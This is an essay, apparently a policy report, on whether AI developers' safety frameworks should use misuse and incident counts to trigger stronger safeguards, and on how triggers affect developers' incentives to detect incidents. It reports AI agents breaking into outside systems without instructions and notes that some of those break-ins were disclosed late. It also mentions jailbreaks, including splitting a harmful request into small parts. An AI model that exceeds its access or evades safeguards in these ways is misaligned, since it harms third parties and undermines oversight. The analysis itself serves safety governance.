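Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not define any of its thresholds as a number of incidents. In the heading "Capability or usage threshold", "usage" seems to mean how much people depend on a model. One threshold, for example, covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets". Misuse data appears among the safeguards. For models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises "red-teaming, bug bounties, and threat intelligence for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". Takedowns thus help Anthropic judge whether its safeguards work, but the policy does not give them a role in deciding whether a model needs those safeguards.

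Observed misuse affects the company's rules for customers more directly. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) draws on "new patterns of misuse" in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. For instance, after state media outlets and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts, Anthropic gathered its scattered rules on such campaigns into one section. It had already prohibited these campaigns, so the change clarified the rules but did not add a technical safeguard. Anthropic updates this policy once a year, which is too slow for a trigger.

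OpenAI's framework also defines its thresholds by what a model can do. METR quotes the framework's general description of Critical capabilities, which create a risk of a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". A model with such capabilities will have no incident record to consult. Past incidents could be useful evidence for High capabilities, which "significantly increase existing risk vectors", but the threshold doesn't require them.

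A single incident has influenced OpenAI without any such rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) names two developments that had underscored the growing risks: the Hugging Face breach and, separately, early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. That overhead is considerable, but the breach and the Astra test results came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have done after the breach alone.

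Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Since safeguards are usually on in real use, a record without incidents can't show that a model is below such a level. The company's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns *additional* expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. To judge whether a model has reached this level from a count of attacks, the company would have to estimate how many would have happened anyway.

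The EU's code of practice gives developers the most freedom to use incident data, because Measure 4.1 lets them add "model propensities, risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics" to its capability tiers. The tiers must include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so the developer always has another threshold to monitor. A capability tier could include "six Tier 1 or 2 events in twelve months", which would be measurable, as the code requires.

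### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's policy has a threshold that can be met before results are observed, though it covers a different danger, AI that greatly speeds up AI research. A company meets it if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic counts a doubling that it can "observe or expect", and defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings the equivalent of nine times as much computing power, a year at the doubled pace would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

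*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the threshold through three versions of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic explained in the filing that much of the evidence came from lagging indicators, by which it meant measures of AI progress, not of harm. These indicators lag because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is over.

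Earlier measurements show why waiting for a clear observation would have been risky. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company that waited until it was certain it had crossed the threshold would be well past it.

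But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, according to Zinner. The filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

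It was also unclear what the announcement would lead to. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold. But the announcement was about a trend, not a particular model, and the company did not think its newest release, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. A trigger should specify whether it applies to one model or to all of the company's work.

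A misuse trigger could borrow the "observe or expect" wording, so that a developer would have to act if it forecast six serious events in the coming year. The developer should record each forecast in advance, with a number, a date and a method, so that an auditor can check it. The trigger would still need to count actual events, because a developer that wants to avoid a burdensome response can forecast too few.

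### Four roles for incident data

A rule can give incident data more or less influence:

| Role | Effect of a rise in incidents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sole trigger | Nothing else can require stronger safeguards | People have to suffer harm first |
| One of several triggers | Requires stronger safeguards, as a capability test also can | More false alarms |
| Check on capability tests | Requires the developer to test the model again | Adds delay, and the new test may have the same flaw |
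| Reason to tighten, never to relax | Adds safeguards, but a clean record can't remove them | Mistaken restrictions may become permanent |

In the example above, a trigger based only on incident data would miss a doubling of the danger in most years. Such a trigger might be good enough for small frauds, which are common and whose victims can often get their money back, but it would be indefensible for biological weapons.

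Using it as **one of several triggers** makes up for some of its insensitivity. Suppose a capability test has a 70% chance of catching a dangerous change and the incident count has a 37% chance. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is

1 − 0.30 × 0.63 = 81%.

If a trigger fires when either a capability test or an incident count crosses its threshold, and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate is almost 10%. That increase is usually worth accepting because the two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. A test may not reveal everything a model can do, and an incident count may miss most of what attackers did.

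Incident data takes little effort to use as a check on a developer's tests, and it can reveal errors in them. Suppose the tests indicate that a model can't carry out a whole attack without human help, and a takedown then shows that the model carried one out. That single case is enough to show that the tests were too easy or that the attacker had better supporting software. However, if the rule only requires more tests, a developer could keep testing while the attacks continue.

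The rule of three supports letting a trigger tighten safeguards but never relax them. After a year with no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about three a year (the 95% upper bound), so a clean year is a poor reason to remove a safeguard. But a trigger with a 5% annual false alarm rate has about a 40% chance of firing by mistake at least once in ten years, and unnecessary restrictions would pile up if they could never be removed. The developer should be able to remove a safeguard if tests show that it does nothing useful or that a replacement works as well.

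For most kinds of misuse, it is best to use incident data as one of several triggers and not to treat a clean record as enough reason to relax precautions. Weaker evidence, such as an attack that may have involved a rival's model, can lead to a test instead.

### A sample rule

Many existing commitments are too loose for an auditor to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. The following rule for cyberattacks avoids such phrases. It uses the four tiers of the earlier scheme and applies to a developer that runs its models on its own servers. The numbers are invented.

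1. **Capability.** If tests show that a model has crossed the cyber threshold, or the developer expects it to do so before release, the developer must install the stronger safeguards before releasing it, whatever the incident record looks like.
2. **Severe event.** If there is at least a 20% chance that a model materially contributed to a Tier 1 event, the developer must limit the function involved to vetted users within 24 hours of learning this, then investigate within 30 days. The same applies, even without proof of harm, if someone steals a model's weights or if agents enter an outsider's systems without instructions to do so. The developer may lift the limit only if it finds that the model did not contribute, or if the method used fails in 300 out of 300 new tests.
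3. **Near miss.** If a near miss scores at least 0.01 expected accidents, the developer must fix the fault or pause the activity within 48 hours.
4. **Count.** If six Tier 1 or 2 events involving the developer's models happen in any twelve months, it must install stronger safeguards within 45 days of discovering the sixth. Events involving an older model count towards the total for its successors.
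5. **Relaxing.** The developer may not remove a safeguard because there have been no incidents. It must present test results, and an outside reviewer must agree.
6. **Responsibility.** A named executive is responsible for each deadline. If one passes, the function involved stays off until the developer has done what the rule requires.

The 300 tests in the second clause come from the rule of three. If the method fails in all 300, the developer can be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time. If two events a year are normal, the level of six in the fourth clause gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. A developer with ten times as many events would need a different level, based on how much harm people will accept and not only on its own past events.

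The second clause can apply before harm occurs, because a developer may never see the harm. After someone steals a model's weights, for example, the developer can't watch what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues recommend immediate escalation for such thefts, for help with weapons of mass destruction, and for loss of control over a model. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox or a new type of human influenza. They would apply this approach where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

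Their paper also identifies a type of incident that the fourth clause would miss, in which the harms are severe only when combined. They applied their criteria for when an incident needs an international response to ten incidents. In one, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour at the peak. No single image met the standard for severe harm, but the incident did when the researchers assessed the images together. EU rules already require financial firms to combine IT incidents that have the same root cause, and the sample rule should do the same. If criminals used one jailbreak to trick 200 people out of $6,000 each, no single theft would reach Tier 2, but the total of $1.2 million would qualify as a Tier 1 event.

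### How the rule handles one severe event

Suppose that on 1 March a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's emergency department for nine hours, which makes it a Tier 1 event. On 30 April investigators send the developer a piece of the malicious code, which resembles code in a user's conversation with the developer's model. The developer estimates a 50% chance that its model materially contributed to the attack.

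By 1 May the developer must limit exploit writing to vetted users. Without this clause, a developer that took as long as in the earlier calculation would not have better safeguards until 28 July. Unvetted security staff lose a useful tool while the limit is in place. If the investigation finds that the model only translated a ransom note, the developer can lift the limit by the end of May. If it finds that the attacker obtained the exploit by splitting the request into small parts, the developer must fix that weakness and pass the 300 tests before lifting the limit.

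The count clause would not have been triggered, because it needs six events and this was only one. But one event can be strong evidence if the developer had expected none. Suppose the developer was 90% sure that its model would contribute to such an attack only once in 50 years, and thought there was a 10% chance that the true rate was once a year. After one attack in the first year, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 68%. A company that expects two ordinary break-ins a year would change its estimate very little after one.

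The rule would have helped Hugging Face less. OpenAI stopped its evaluations on 20 July, the day it linked the breach to its agents, so the severe-event clause would not have made it act any sooner. The near-miss clause might have prompted earlier action if someone had scored the 27 June alert at 0.01 or more. OpenAI would then have had to fix the fault or pause the test run by 29 June, 12 days before the agents began to break in.

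## Keeping the trigger from discouraging detection

Most deadlines in the sample rule start when the developer learns of an event. A developer that doesn't learn of a sixth break-in never has to install the stronger safeguards. It can stay ignorant by assigning fewer people to read logs, without hiding or falsifying anything.

### When looking pays

Suppose a model has contributed to serious misuse that nobody has noticed. If the developer finds out, the trigger requires safeguards that cost it *C*, including lost sales. If it doesn't look, someone else may still trace the harm to its model later. Call the chance of that *q*, and the resulting loss in lawsuits, fines and customers *L*. If a developer that finds the problem first avoids this loss, looking pays only when

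*q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *q* is 0.1, *L* is $200 million and *C* is $50 million. Not looking then costs $20 million on average, while looking costs $50 million. If outside audits raise *q* to 0.4, the average cost of not looking rises to $80 million and looking becomes cheaper. The two choices cost the same when *q* is 0.25. The victims' losses count in this calculation only to the extent that the developer pays for them.

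Searching also costs money and often finds nothing. If there is a 30% chance of there being something to find, the audited developer gains an average of 0.3 × ($80 million − $50 million) = $9 million from looking. A monitoring programme that costs more would still lose money.

Finding a problem first rarely avoids the whole loss, because victims can sue and may use the developer's own report as evidence. If the developer still pays a share *s* of the loss, the condition becomes

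(*q* − *s*) × *L* > *C*.

Even with *q* at 0.4, the developer no longer benefits from looking once *s* reaches 0.15. If *s* is larger than *q*, bigger lawsuits make looking even less worthwhile, because the developer is more likely to pay if it looks than if it doesn't.

Whoever writes the trigger can change *C*. If a rule fires at six events, nearly all the cost comes with the sixth, so a developer that has recorded five has the strongest reason to stop searching. If each recorded event instead required $10 million of testing and repairs, searching would be worthwhile whenever *q* was above 0.05 (ignoring *s*).

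Few executives would do this calculation explicitly. But a monitoring team has to defend its budget every year if its findings keep delaying products, and people can easily assume that a team is succeeding because it finds nothing.

### What bonuses did to injury counts

Most workers at BP's Texas City refinery received a bonus based on the whole site's performance. Cost cutting determined 50% of the bonus, and safety, measured by recordable injuries, determined 10%. Senior managers had individual contracts in which health, safety and environmental measures usually made up less than 20%. These contracts covered vehicle accidents but not leaks.

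Hopkins observes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that even this small weight seems to have driven the reported injury rate very low. He suggests that a bonus also works as praise, which may matter more than the money. The figures can't show how much of the low rate came from fewer injuries and how much from fewer reports.

He supports including process safety in bonuses, as the Baker panel recommended, but warns that attaching any consequence to an indicator gives people a reason to "manage the indicator itself". He puts more trust in counts of failures because people can't understate them without some dishonesty, but that trust is harder to justify for AI. Workers can often see or smell a refinery leak, so it goes uncounted only if someone decides not to record it. With AI, a manager can move reviewers to another project in good conscience, and the count of harmful answers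 will fall because fewer people are looking for them.

When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed bonuses for injury-free work in 2012, several experts thought they could discourage workers from reporting injuries, but only two studies had tested this and neither found a link. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed about 1,000 apprentices. Reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined workers over injuries, but it had little association with bonuses. A survey can't prove that discipline caused the lower reporting. Still, a trigger that shuts off a product is more like discipline than a missed bonus, so the finding on discipline is the more worrying of the two.

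Hopkins also advises judging managers on things they control. A developer could base its head of monitoring's bonus on the share of planted cases the team finds, and ensure that a rise in real incidents never reduces the bonus.

### A duty to report without a duty to search

US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and they face fines for knowingly failing to do so. The law explicitly does not require them to search for such material.

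Many platforms search anyway, but to very different degrees. In 2023 Meta's services made about 30 million reports and Apple made 267. The companies' services differ, but a gap this large mainly reflects how much each company searches, so nobody could use these figures to judge which company's users share more of the material.

Lawmakers had a constitutional reason not to require searches. If the government compels a company to search its users' files, a court may treat the search as the government's own. Government searches normally require a warrant, and without one the court may exclude the evidence from a trial. A law that made AI developers look for criminals among their users could have the same problem. Requiring developers to measure how often a classifier fails, and to send the results to a safety regulator instead of the police, would probably carry less risk.

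AI incident laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53 starts the reporting deadline when the developer discovers an incident, but doesn't specify how hard the developer must look for one. The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to track serious incidents as well as report them, but the Act itself doesn't set a minimum level of searching.

### Immunity and safe harbours

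American aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, waives its usual penalty if the person broke a rule inadvertently, reported it within ten days and has no recent violations. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA first tried to run the system itself, but handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a neutral body as an important part of the design.

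NASA's system would need changes to work for a trigger. It protects individuals, whereas the burden of an AI trigger falls on a company. Removing names also makes it impossible to count events against a particular developer, and voluntary reports don't show how common a problem is. The FAA's programme for airlines is a better model. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation at once and carries out a fix that the FAA accepts. An AI version could waive the developer's fine but still count the event towards the trigger that requires safeguards.

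*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would give developers a safe harbour, which is protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually for participating in good faith. But someone has to judge good faith, and a company could promptly report every problem it knows about while never looking for any.

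Broad immunity also leaves victims to pay for the damage, as when a hospital can't sue a developer that reported its own failure. A narrower safe harbour could make the report inadmissible but still let the victim sue and use the underlying logs as evidence. This is fairer, but it leaves *s* higher, so the developer has less reason to look for failures. Another option is to reduce damages when a developer reports promptly and have a public fund pay the victim the difference.

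*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the Trump administration's support for legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to make the government a liability shield for AI companies. More liability can encourage detection, but only if a developer that finds a problem itself pays much less than one that gets caught.

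The White House has been more generous to companies that suffer attacks. Its AI task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). The recommendation seems meant for victims of AI-driven attacks rather than AI developers, but it would affect developers too. If a hospital can describe an attack without fear of a fine, investigators are more likely to trace it, which raises *q*. However, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) noted in November that the US law behind sharing cyberattack information would expire in December.

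Victims and bystanders are useful sources because they lose nothing if the trigger is activated. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public.

### Required monitoring

A rule can set a minimum amount of monitoring so that developers can't choose to do less. It could also require the random audits and planted cases described earlier, then base the trigger on the estimated number of events instead of the number found. Suppose a developer finds four break-ins and half of the planted cases, so the estimate is eight. If it cuts its monitoring and finds only two break-ins and a quarter of the planted cases, the estimate is still eight. The cut saves money on reviewers but doesn't move the developer further from the trigger.

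Dividing the number of break-ins found by the detection rate doesn't help when the developer finds none, because the result is zero whatever the rate. The rule therefore also needs a minimum detection rate, such as half of the planted cases for each kind of misuse. Outsiders should plant the cases, since the developer could choose ones that are easy to detect.

Even then, a company can meet the requirement by tuning its monitors to the testers' tricks, without looking very hard for anything else. Required monitoring also raises the same privacy problems as any random audit, and it can't cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

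### Independent investigation

Outside investigators can find related events that a company missed or preferred not to pursue. But most investigations begin only after someone knows about an event. A developer may search less for events if it expects every discovery to bring in investigators, so the rule should reserve full investigations for serious events.

Who pays the investigators strongly affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some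 of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

AI companies are about to hire auditors under an arrangement closer to Gujarat's old one. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the White House's accord with AI companies is not binding, but that on 3 December 2026 they agreed on an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. A shared fund and random assignment would weaken that incentive, though few auditing firms may have the necessary skills yet.

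### Whistleblowers

Employees can raise *q* because they know what their company has found and how hard it looked. For example, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. These employees can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have no protection under this law, nor may a contractor who reads flagged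 conversations.

The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive also covers contractors and former staff, and a company that dismisses someone for reporting has to prove it had another reason. The protection is weaker here because the person needs reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach, and those are hard to establish when lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal tests.

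Even when an incident goes undetected, whistleblowers can reveal that managers cut the monitoring. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer commits to a specific amount of monitoring in its framework, doing less is a violation that employees covered by the law can safely report. They have much less to report if the framework is vague.

### Penalties for late discovery

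A regulator could also fine a developer for finding an event late instead of for having one. In the first example, where *q* is 0.1, a fine *F* for getting caught would make looking worthwhile only if

0.1 × ($200 million + *F*) > $50 million,

so *F* would have to exceed $300 million. SB 53's fines stop at $1 million per violation. If audits raised *q* to 0.2, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough. Fines and audits therefore work much better together than either does alone.

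A badly designed fine for late detection would punish companies for the searches it was meant to encourage. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, while reviewing old transcripts. If the company had expected a fine for finding the break-in seven months late, it would have had a reason not to read those transcripts. The fine should apply only when an outsider finds the event first and the required monitoring would have caught it earlier. The second condition will be hard to prove, but investigators can run the required monitors on the old logs to see whether they raise an alarm.

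### Reforms proposed in 2026

GovAI published seven recommendations for incident reporting in September 2026. They pull the incentive to look in different directions:

| Recommendation | Likely effect on the incentive to look |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Weakens it unless reporting a near miss costs little |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Also gives more findings a cost |
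| Require independent investigation of serious events | Raises *q*, but makes each finding more expensive |
| Make it easier to trace agents | Raises *q* |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Raises *q*, because outsiders can check later |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Lowers *s* |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | Adds some cost, but shows other developers what to look for |

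None of the seven recommendations imposes a duty to search. They make sense as a package, but a government that adopted only the first two could discourage detection.

The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists ten practices, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. It also advises developers to work with independent auditors and give affected outsiders ways to report problems. But the practices are voluntary and concern agents in training and evaluation, so they leave out most misuse by customers.

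The White House's Super Intelligence Force has relied on pressure. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is designing a reporting system for them that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends in February 2027. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Michael has also threatened export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

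These threats increase what a developer loses if it gets caught, but not its chance of getting caught. A demand for immediate disclosure also covers only what a company already knows.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would combine incident reporting with independent audits and emergency powers, and would override some state laws, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. Its effect on detection would depend heavily on whether auditors could examine logs that the developer had not reviewed.

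The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Why companies disclosed incidents anyway

Several companies disclosed embarrassing incidents in 2026, although the inequality suggests that they should keep quiet. In some of these cases, an outsider already knew part of what had happened. Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's three break-ins, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

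OpenAI also waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A developer that detects an event can therefore still be slow to tell the people affected.

Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence against the inequality. The Philadelphia police had not noticed the false murder tip and the State Department had not processed the visa applications, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about both for a long time. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government.

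Anthropic may have disclosed the incidents partly out of concern for the people affected and partly to protect its reputation for safety. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors who later learned of undisclosed intrusions could have sued. After the Hugging Face breach, journalists and officials were looking for similar cases, so Anthropic may have judged that *q* was higher than usual. The incidents had also done little damage, so admitting them would hurt the company less.

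The government's reaction gave other companies mixed incentives to detect and report incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the visa applications prompted the task force's first action, so a company that came forward drew a new authority's attention. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report the tip. That criticism is useful if it pushes companies to search their logs sooner, but harmful if they conclude that they should say nothing.

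These cases can't show what share of incidents companies disclose, because the incidents they kept secret are missing. Most of the cases also involve agents that entered other people's systems, where a victim might notice. When a user gets help with a pathogen, there is no victim to notice until it is too late, so *q* may be much lower for the most dangerous misuse.

More importantly, none of these disclosures automatically triggered a requirement for costly safeguards. Companies that report freely today might search less once each finding counts towards a trigger. A developer or regulator can test for this by having outsiders plant cases during the year before the trigger takes effect and the year after. If the monitors find 40 of 100 planted cases in the first year and only 25 of 100 equally difficult ones in the second, a drop that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.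 The trigger would be the first explanation to investigate, and a fall in the count of real incidents over the same two years would not be good evidence that safety had improved.
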